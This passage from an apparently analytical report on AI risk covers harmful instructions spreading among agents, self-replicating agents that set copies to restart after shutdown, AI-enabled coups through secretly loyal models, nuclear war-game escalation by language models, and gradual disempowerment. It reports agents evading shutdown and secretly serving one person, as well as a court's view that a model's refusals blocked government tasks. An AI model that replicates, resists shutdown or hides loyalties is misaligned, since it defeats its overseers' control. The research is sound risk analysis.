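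In another case, a researcher complained about a real breach of privacy and pressed the agent to make amends until it agreed to leave the chat server. It dropped that plan as soon as its owner told it to stay. The problem was easy to correct, but only because the owner was watching and the agent recognised them.

The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in early software and had given the agents unusual freedom. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work independently. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents behave among hostile strangers than of how they pursue their own plans.

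Agents passed both risks and warnings to each other. One agent adopted rules that an outsider could rewrite, then shared them with another agent without being asked. In another case, a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents. The one that had refused warned the one that had complied, and they agreed to be more careful.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each affected agent passes an error or a harmful instruction to k others, and each recipient accepts it with probability q. On average, each affected agent then affects k × q more. If that number is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

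With k = 20 and q = 0.03, each affected agent affects 0.6 others. Counting the first agent, the average total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

With q = 0.06, each affected agent affects 1.2 others on average, and the average total grows without limit. The twentieth round alone would add about 38 agents. A small increase in how readily agents accept a message can therefore turn a limited spread into one that keeps growing.

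Growth isn't certain even then, because the first few agents may happen to affect nobody. Let x be the chance that a chain starting from one agent dies out. Each of the 20 recipients must either reject the message, with probability 0.94, or accept it and start a chain that also dies out, with probability 0.06x. So

x = (0.94 + 0.06x)²⁰,

which gives x ≈ 0.67. Two outbreaks in three would end by themselves. A platform that had seen a couple of them fade might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

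Real agents break most of the model's assumptions, including the assumption that they all spread a message equally. In the simulated outbreaks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents affected early enough to pass the problem on affected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. The three biggest spreaders directly affected 19, 16 and 12 others. This unevenness makes outbreaks more erratic, but it also helps defenders, who can prevent a disproportionate share of the harm by screening what the most widely read agents produce. They would have to act quickly, because the median time between an agent writing harmful material and another agent being affected by it was three simulation steps.

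Agents also differ in which messages they accept. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested self-spreading messages and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The first agent to receive the message refused it and warned the next. If half of all recipients were immune and the rest had a q of 0.06, the average q would be 0.03, k × q would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the outbreak would die out, provided the two kinds of agent mix. Where susceptible agents deal mainly with one another, k × q is still 1.2 among them, and if they share a model, the same message may work on all of them.

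The model also assumes that there is an unlimited supply of new recipients and that affected agents never recover. In a finite group, messages increasingly reach agents that already have them, which slows the spread. Owners can reset an affected agent, although a file it kept may cause the problem again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more detailed epidemiological model that separates receiving a harmful message from acting on it. In that model, the average number of further cases each case causes has to be estimated for each deployment, because testing whether one agent accepts one message isn't enough to determine it.

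Spread doesn't require agents to contact each other. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool on a public server that many agents use. If an attacker alters it, agents at dozens of unconnected organisations could receive the same harmful instructions within hours, so k could be in the thousands. Agents increasingly write such tools. The UK's AISI found that the share of tools on one common type of server that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

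### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that could copy itself would need only computers to run on, whereas a harmful message needs other people's agents to carry it. Reid and colleagues use the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, forming an unauthorised population that is hard to eliminate.

In AISI's tests of capabilities that self-replication would require, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings, so a model wouldn't necessarily succeed 60% of the time on the real internet. Replication also requires several steps in succession. If there were four, and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), although an agent that could keep trying would need to succeed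 only once.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed agents to break into machines on a contained test network and copy themselves there. In two runs, the agent also set its copy to restart if somebody stopped it. Nobody had asked for this or rewarded it, and the researchers removed the restart mechanism when they found it. Because the agents were told to replicate, the experiment doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, but it does suggest that stopping a copy may not be enough to get rid of it.

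In the disclosed incidents of 2026 in which AI companies' agents reached outside systems, no agent established a self-sustaining population of copies. Open weights would remove one obstacle to this, because an agent running on a closed model would first have to steal the weights. Any such agent would still need powerful hardware and a way to pay for it, so companies that rent out computers or handle payments could do a good deal to prevent rogue replication.

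### Could many limited agents add up to general intelligence?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". Most safety work assumes instead that AGI would arrive as a single system that its developer could test.

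The argument is mainly economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents. Common standards then let these agents find one another and trade work. In one example, an agent preparing a financial report gets company filings from a second agent, then has a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. If such trading spread to enough kinds of work, the network might be able to do almost anything. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. There might be no developer placed to notice it.

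The example is weaker than it looks because the four agents differ largely in their tools, and a company could give all of those tools to one good agent. Single agents have also improved faster than was assumed in the argument. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizon on software tasks, measured by how long the work takes a person, at under three hours. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If one model can soon do nearly everything, general ability will arrive in a single system before any patchwork forms. However, better models would also improve a patchwork, and specialists could still be cheaper to use.

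*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which a team whose members have complementary skills can do more than any one of them. But it notes that AI teams in practice have severe difficulty communicating and working towards the same end, even when all the members are copies of one model. Both points are consistent with a comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues, in which groups did no better than a lone agent on average but much better on financial analysis.

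The hypothesis would gain support if networks of agents regularly, and in many unrelated fields, solved problems that no member could solve alone with the same tools and budget. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work and keep gaining new abilities. The hypothesis would lose support if groups outperformed single agents only on tasks that are easy to split up, or if the effort of coordinating grew as fast as the groups did. So far the evidence leans against it. Millions of agents joined Moltbook but had little sustained conversation and even less division of labour, though the site wasn't designed for work.

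### Making strangers accountable

Researchers have proposed several ways to restore some of the control that an open setting lacks. Each would make someone easier to find or stop, and would therefore also threaten privacy and openness.

| Measure | Who could act | What it could do | Cost in privacy and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A standards body, with government funding | Link an agent to an accountable owner | Anonymous use becomes harder, including for dissidents and whistleblowers |
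| Reputation | Platforms and registries, under common rules | Warn others about an agent's past conduct | It needs a lasting record of dealings, and newcomers start at a disadvantage |
| Incident reporting | Organisations that run agents, and a body to collect reports | Let others fix a problem before it reaches them | Reports may reveal private messages, or weaknesses that attackers can use |
| Duties on hosts | Cloud companies and their regulators | Limit or shut down an agent's computing power | Hosts have to identify customers and watch what they run |
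| Duties on payment services | Card networks, banks and their regulators | Refuse or reverse an agent's payments | They gain a detailed record of what people's agents buy |

Agents first need reliable identities, because the other measures work poorly if a banned agent can return under a new name or one agent can pose as many. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare these credentials to the certificates that secure websites, which became almost universal after the service Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically.

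Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because no central office can notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits a short task better than an agent that runs for months. To stop one person from registering thousands of agents as if they had different owners, an issuer could allow each person only one basic credential, but it would then have to check official documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which not everybody has. An identity also shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is honest or an attacker has taken it over.

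Reputation systems are easy to corrupt. A dishonest seller could create a hundred agents to praise the one that deals with the hospital, and Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to overweight praise when they summarise opinions. Accusations are no more reliable. After the agent in the *Agents of Chaos* study disabled its email, another agent put it on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the password's owner had asked for the deletion. In a later test, an impostor got the same agent to email its whole mailing list an accusation against an invented person. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that an agent forfeits for misconduct, which would deter some fraud but also favour owners with money.

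Incident reporting requires less agreement than identifying agents does, because any group of willing organisations can start it. Computer emergency response teams already do similar work for ordinary cyberattacks. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict the reports to vetted people and monitoring systems so that attackers couldn't learn from them. This would also make it harder for the public to judge whether anyone had fixed the reported problems.

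Payment services have made the most practical progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, notifies the shop, its bank and the customer's bank that an agent is making the purchase. Visa and Stripe have launched equivalents. A service that can recognise an agent can set a spending limit for it or block it. These controls do little about agents that cause harm without buying anything, or that pay with cryptocurrency.

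A hosting company can completely cut off an agent running on its own machines, but not one hosted elsewhere or run at home from a downloaded model. Stopping a fast-moving failure would require many companies to act together. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has brought these companies together to plan for this, and that it's unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted innocent customers' agents along with harmful ones.

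These powers would also need limits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could take over the central services that keep agents in check. A registry that can disable a dangerous agent everywhere could also disable the agents of a government's critics.

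## AI in armed forces and governments

Armies and ministries can give their AI systems orders and switch them off, an authority that nobody has over agents on the open internet. These institutions can also kill, imprison and confiscate, and the people affected can't switch to a competitor as a company's customers can. If a targeting system picks the wrong house, nobody can undo the strike, whereas an online shop whose agent refunds the wrong customer only loses some money.

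A state can fail to control its AI systems, for example because officers approve strikes they had no time to check. The opposite danger is that one leader controls the systems completely, with no soldiers or officials left who could refuse an order. Reducing one danger can increase the other. For example, a weapon that always follows orders is less likely to start an unwanted fight, but it will also fire on a crowd if its commander orders it to.

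### One decision at three levels of delegation

Suppose an air force is hunting for mobile missile launchers, and a drone films a truck beside a farmhouse.

At the lowest level of delegation, the system only provides information. It marks a truck as a possible launcher, and an officer decides what to do. She may have half an hour to watch the footage, compare it with intercepted radio messages and send a second drone to look again. But she may miss whatever the system leaves out. If it doesn't mark a family car behind a farmhouse, for example, she may never learn that people are at home.

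At the next level, the system proposes a strike, specifying the weapon, the time and an estimate of civilian deaths, and the officer approves or refuses it. The time she can spend on each proposal now depends on how many arrive. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and four officers each spend ten hours a day checking. Together they have 2,400 minutes, enough for 120 proposals. If the system produces 600 a day, they can check one in five properly or spend four minutes on each.

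An officer's approval becomes a formality when she has less time than a check requires. It can also become one when she has plenty of time but sees only the system's own summary and has nothing to compare it with, or when her superiors blame her for every launcher that escapes but never for a mistaken approval. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) warns that people might come to carry out an AI system's proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would in effect leave the system in charge. Most testers of Anthropic's coding agent behaved similarly, though they weren't soldiers and no lives depended on their decisions.

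At the highest level of autonomy, the system acts within set limits. For example, a commander might authorise it to destroy launchers in one valley until midnight. She decides using a map and a forecast, before anyone has seen the individual targets or what is near them. An operator may be able to call off a strike, but not in time if the system fires ten seconds after identifying a target and the operator needs a minute to understand the situation. People therefore exercise control mainly by choosing the limits, and a smaller area, a shorter period and a cap on the number of strikes all give them more control.

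The US military is preparing for a move up these levels. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the principles say that humans currently initiate actions, but foresee systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the passage on AI comes from a chapter about the future. However, a human in the loop could still have only four minutes, or four seconds, to decide.

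The usual definitions of autonomous weapons exclude systems that require human approval, even when that approval is a formality. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, so a system that waits for an officer's click does not count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what the term covers.

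### The case for delegating more

Some military decisions leave people too little time to deliberate. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second that a ship first detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If the crew had to discuss each interception, they would lose the ship. The case for letting a system act on its own within limits is strongest here, because the target is easy to recognise and there are usually few civilians over open sea. The case is weaker for the truck at the farmhouse, because a half-hour delay might let a launcher escape but wouldn't usually lead to the loss of the air force's base.

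Opponents can create time pressure too. The new American doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This shows how much cheap drones matter, but it is weaker evidence for autonomy because people can pilot drones remotely.

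A second argument is that machines might make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers. If a system did better than people on the same targets, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. But a system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it chooses more targets. Suppose officers choose 20 targets a day and get 5% wrong, which is one mistaken strike. A system that chooses 200 a day and gets 2% wrong makes four. An army would have to limit the number of strikes to keep the benefit for civilians, but greater speed is one of its main reasons for buying the system.

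Deterrence is another reason a government might automate retaliation. An enemy may hope to win by killing the commanders or cutting their communications, and a system that would retaliate without them removes that hope. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them. But if leaders can't call off the retaliation, they can't stop a strike triggered by a false alarm.

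### War games with language models

Researchers can't observe AI systems in a real nuclear crisis, so they simulate one. Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary nations, all run by copies of the same model, choose actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

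In the more recent *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in crises between two nuclear powers. The experiment consisted of 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

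| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. The last column also includes outcomes the models did not choose. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The models used smaller nuclear weapons much more often, and Payne calls the rates remarkably high by historical standards.

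The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when they were losing. At most they became less violent. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down, and opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level moves.

Time pressure had the most worrying effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

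These games differ from advising a real commander in several ways. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of whom was tolerant of risk. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, which gives a model that is trying to win a reason to escalate. No lives were at stake. A real adviser answers to a person who has other sources and wants to avoid losing a city. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. By Payne's account, it found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

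The percentages therefore don't predict how often a real system would recommend a nuclear strike. The sensitivity to framing still matters, because it affects how a ministry should test a system. If testers gave GPT-5.2 only crises without deadlines, they could conclude that it was cautious, but real crises tend to have deadlines. Tests also need to cover more than fighting. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, includes scenarios on proliferation and arms control.

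A model that only advises could still contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose two governments each rely on a model that never recommends concessions. One side's missile unit fires by accident, and the other side's model classifies the launch as deliberate and proposes a larger reply. Officials have six minutes to decide. They could stop the exchange at several points, by telephoning the other government or waiting for a second report, but they are less likely to do so if they have spent years approving the model's proposals without checking them.

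### Rules on weapons and nuclear launch

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires reviews of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, and all three levels of delegation could satisfy it.

In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes instructions that the new command's planners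 received two months after Hegseth's speech.

Congress has considered making the rules more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would give the office that tests the weapons far more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

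None of those requirements sets a minimum time for an officer to consider a strike. But if the records included how long each approval took and how often officers refused, an inspector could see when approval had become a formality.

The same draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The prohibition would therefore stop an AI system from launching a weapon by itself but allow it to identify an attack or choose targets. A president with a few minutes to act on such a system's warning would still decide whether to launch, but would know little beyond what the system had reported.

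In a political commitment between the two largest developers of AI, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify that the other is complying, because the relevant software is in each country's most secret systems.

International law has moved more slowly. In October 2026, 163 states in the United Nations General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote isn't binding, and states that have the technology are reluctant to give it up.

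Talks that could have led to a treaty took place in Geneva in November, under a convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts had already drafted possible elements of a treaty. Human Rights Watch wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on others. But decisions under the convention require consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the 128 member states will keep talking until 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without Russia, but it would not cover some of the armies that most need to be restrained.

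### Who decides how the military may use a model

An AI company can limit what an army does with its model, through the contract or through training. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent much of 2026 fighting over whether companies should set such limits. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considers AI not yet reliable enough, or in mass domestic surveillance, which it regards as a violation of fundamental rights. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

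The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

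The majority's main concern was reliability. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to respond when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling forces a contractor to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being labelled a security threat.

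The majority's concern is serious, since a weapon that stops working for reasons its crew can't predict endangers them and perhaps others. There is also a democratic objection to letting a company decide what an elected government may do. But the Pentagon could have met both concerns by choosing another supplier, a much milder step than a designation that also covers contractors' work for the department. If the threat of that designation leads suppliers to drop their limits, the government will lose one of the few outside checks on how it uses AI.

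### How AI could help a small group seize power

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to surround the legislature. Today he needs soldiers to obey, officers to pass on the order and officials to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them may refuse, delay or warn the press. Even dictators depend on such people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do enough of this work to make their cooperation unnecessary. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

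Their argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They don't claim that current systems could sustain a coup. They describe three routes to a coup, which a plotter could combine.

**Systems loyal to one leader.** A US president could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that answer to the president's office. Courts, legislators and budget rules make this harder. Replacing a large part of an army takes years, so opponents would have time to object if they knew about it. But the public might not be told, as happened when the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine. Even if a court ruled against the president, somebody would have to enforce the order, and by then the president's systems might be doing the work of the police.

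Rules that the executive sets for itself are weaker still, because it can change them. US Department of Homeland Security policy forbids arrests, searches and denials of benefits based solely on an AI system's output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the policy, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must document the reasons and can't override the law. But because one appointee can lift the policy's limits, they offer little protection against that appointee's superiors.

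Most rules on military AI don't address the risk of a commander using it to stage a coup. They aim to keep weapons under their commanders' control, which doesn't help when the commander is the plotter. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and an AI system would need an equivalent. This is technically difficult, and generals have little enthusiasm for it because they would have to accept that a weapon might sometimes not carry out an order.

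**Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to one person. The model would pass its tests, enter service across the government and start acting for that person when it received a signal. Existing checks include security vetting and testing before use, but the Hacker-Opus experiment showed that such testing is unreliable. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems specifically for secret loyalties.

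But such a plot would be fragile. The hidden loyalty would have to survive every later round of training and then work on the first attempt, in many systems at once. One engineer who noticed something odd could expose it. Buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would force the plotters to corrupt every supplier's systems or leave some that could resist.

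**Exclusive access to capability.** A few senior people in a government or an AI project could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into rivals' networks until they were strong enough to take over. Competition is the main existing check, but it would fail if one of the leading companies pulled far ahead, or if a government took control of several and restricted who could use their best models. Even a lead of a few months might be enough, since the final stage of a coup can be over in days.

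Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several institutions. For example, the legislature and the courts could have access to systems as capable as the president's. But a system that can design weapons becomes easier to steal or misuse as more people get access to it. The legislature might need a strong system to detect plots and find flaws in the government's software, but it doesn't need one that can design weapons.

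All three routes depend on AI doing what the plotters want. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who seized power this way would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize it from them. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. This might deter a careful plotter, but a desperate or overconfident one would expose everybody to the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup.

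The argument's plausibility depends on how much of the state AI must replace before people can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. A coup needs only enough military units to act while the others stay in their barracks. If a few thousand autonomous vehicles could replace those units, the danger would arise long before AI could run a country. But the new rulers would still need people to repair the vehicles, supply the fuel and staff the hospitals, so a general strike could defeat them unless AI had also taken over much of that work.

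## Economies and public services that come to depend on AI

A general strike can defeat a coup because a country can't run without its workers. Workers could lose that power without any coup if companies and public services replaced them with AI through a long series of reasonable decisions. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled or was faulty. It would be a passive loss of control, as in the earlier case of the tax authority that had let its human assessors go.

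### Critch's automated economy

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the delegation grid, describes how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, competing software companies sell a tool that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies can make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

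At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Competition law doesn't help, because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

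Critch then changes the details but keeps the same ending. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. In his example of a group walking to a restaurant, someone who wanders off will rejoin the others, and different people can lead without changing the group's destination. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert adds that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms. Correcting or closing one company would achieve little, because competition would push its rivals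 in the same direction. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual AI systems.

Critch gave every version the same ending, so the stories illustrate his claim but don't test it. Research he cites also shows that companies have sometimes competed to raise standards rather than lower them, and that the pattern is likely to vary between industries.

### Would aligned systems warn their owners?

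In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story works only if the AI systems are misaligned. Shareholders want to stay alive as well as benefit from their company, he argued, so an aligned AI chief executive would tell its board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

Critch replied that a board could gradually give up control of an AI chief executive even if the AI was trying to follow the board's wishes. At first the AI regularly checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide more on its own. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and competition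 law may hinder an agreement.

Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned, because a system that serves its owners only when they can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths, has exactly the kind of fault that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work the checks would take. A system that skipped checks a small team could do in a couple of days might start out only slightly misaligned, but skipping them would be a much more serious failure if they took a large fraction of the effort spent on training the system.

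Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost too little for competition to eliminate those who did it. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and a more generous one saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. The fall is even smaller in a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share saved. The generous investor's wealth would grow by a factor of

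10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which would leave about 69% of the original share. But this conclusion depends on generosity being cheap. Someone who saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought that groups interested only in growth could gain a series of small early advantages, each too slight for governments to act on, and eventually dominate. They would do so partly by cooperating with similar groups elsewhere. Christiano doubted that they would cooperate because, for example, American manufacturers that freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would lose out to American manufacturers that sold theirs.

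They did not agree. Christiano's objection is stronger against the end of the story than against the middle. An aligned adviser would surely warn that the oxygen was running out, and governments would have strong reason to act. But years earlier, the same adviser could truthfully tell each board that automating one more department was in the company's interest.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and this need may do more to keep them serving people. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

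People earn wages and spend them on things they want. Workers receive about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, which would bring automation closer. People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

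The most harmful cultural ideas have tended to limit their own spread, because they need living followers to pass them on. AI systems that write and pass on material could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of later models' training data. Even models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a character can spread because AI systems reproduce it easily.

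A state needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its police and army. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. A leader could exploit this to seize power, but people could also lose their influence without anyone intending it.

These losses can reinforce one another. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can live on the payments, but they now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, people can't put pressure on it by withholding taxes or labour. They can still vote, but AI systems may supply much of the information they base their votes on. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving a problem in one institution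 puts more strain on another.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

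### The evidence for each premise

The argument has five premises, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that live on oil revenue can become less responsive to their citizens | Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy |
| AI will remove most of that need | AI can compete with people at many kinds of mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks | Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation |
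| Institutions would then serve people less well | Tobacco companies worked against the public interest for decades, even when companies needed people | People would still have votes, property and legal rights |
| Each loss would make the others harder to reverse | Companies already use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion | People who lose out may organise and resist |
| The result could be catastrophic | No society has gone through it, so the case rests on theory | Supporting people might take only a tiny share of a much larger economy |

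Oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the first premise. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, staff the government and defend the country. A state that relied on AI for all of this would need its citizens less than any oil state does.

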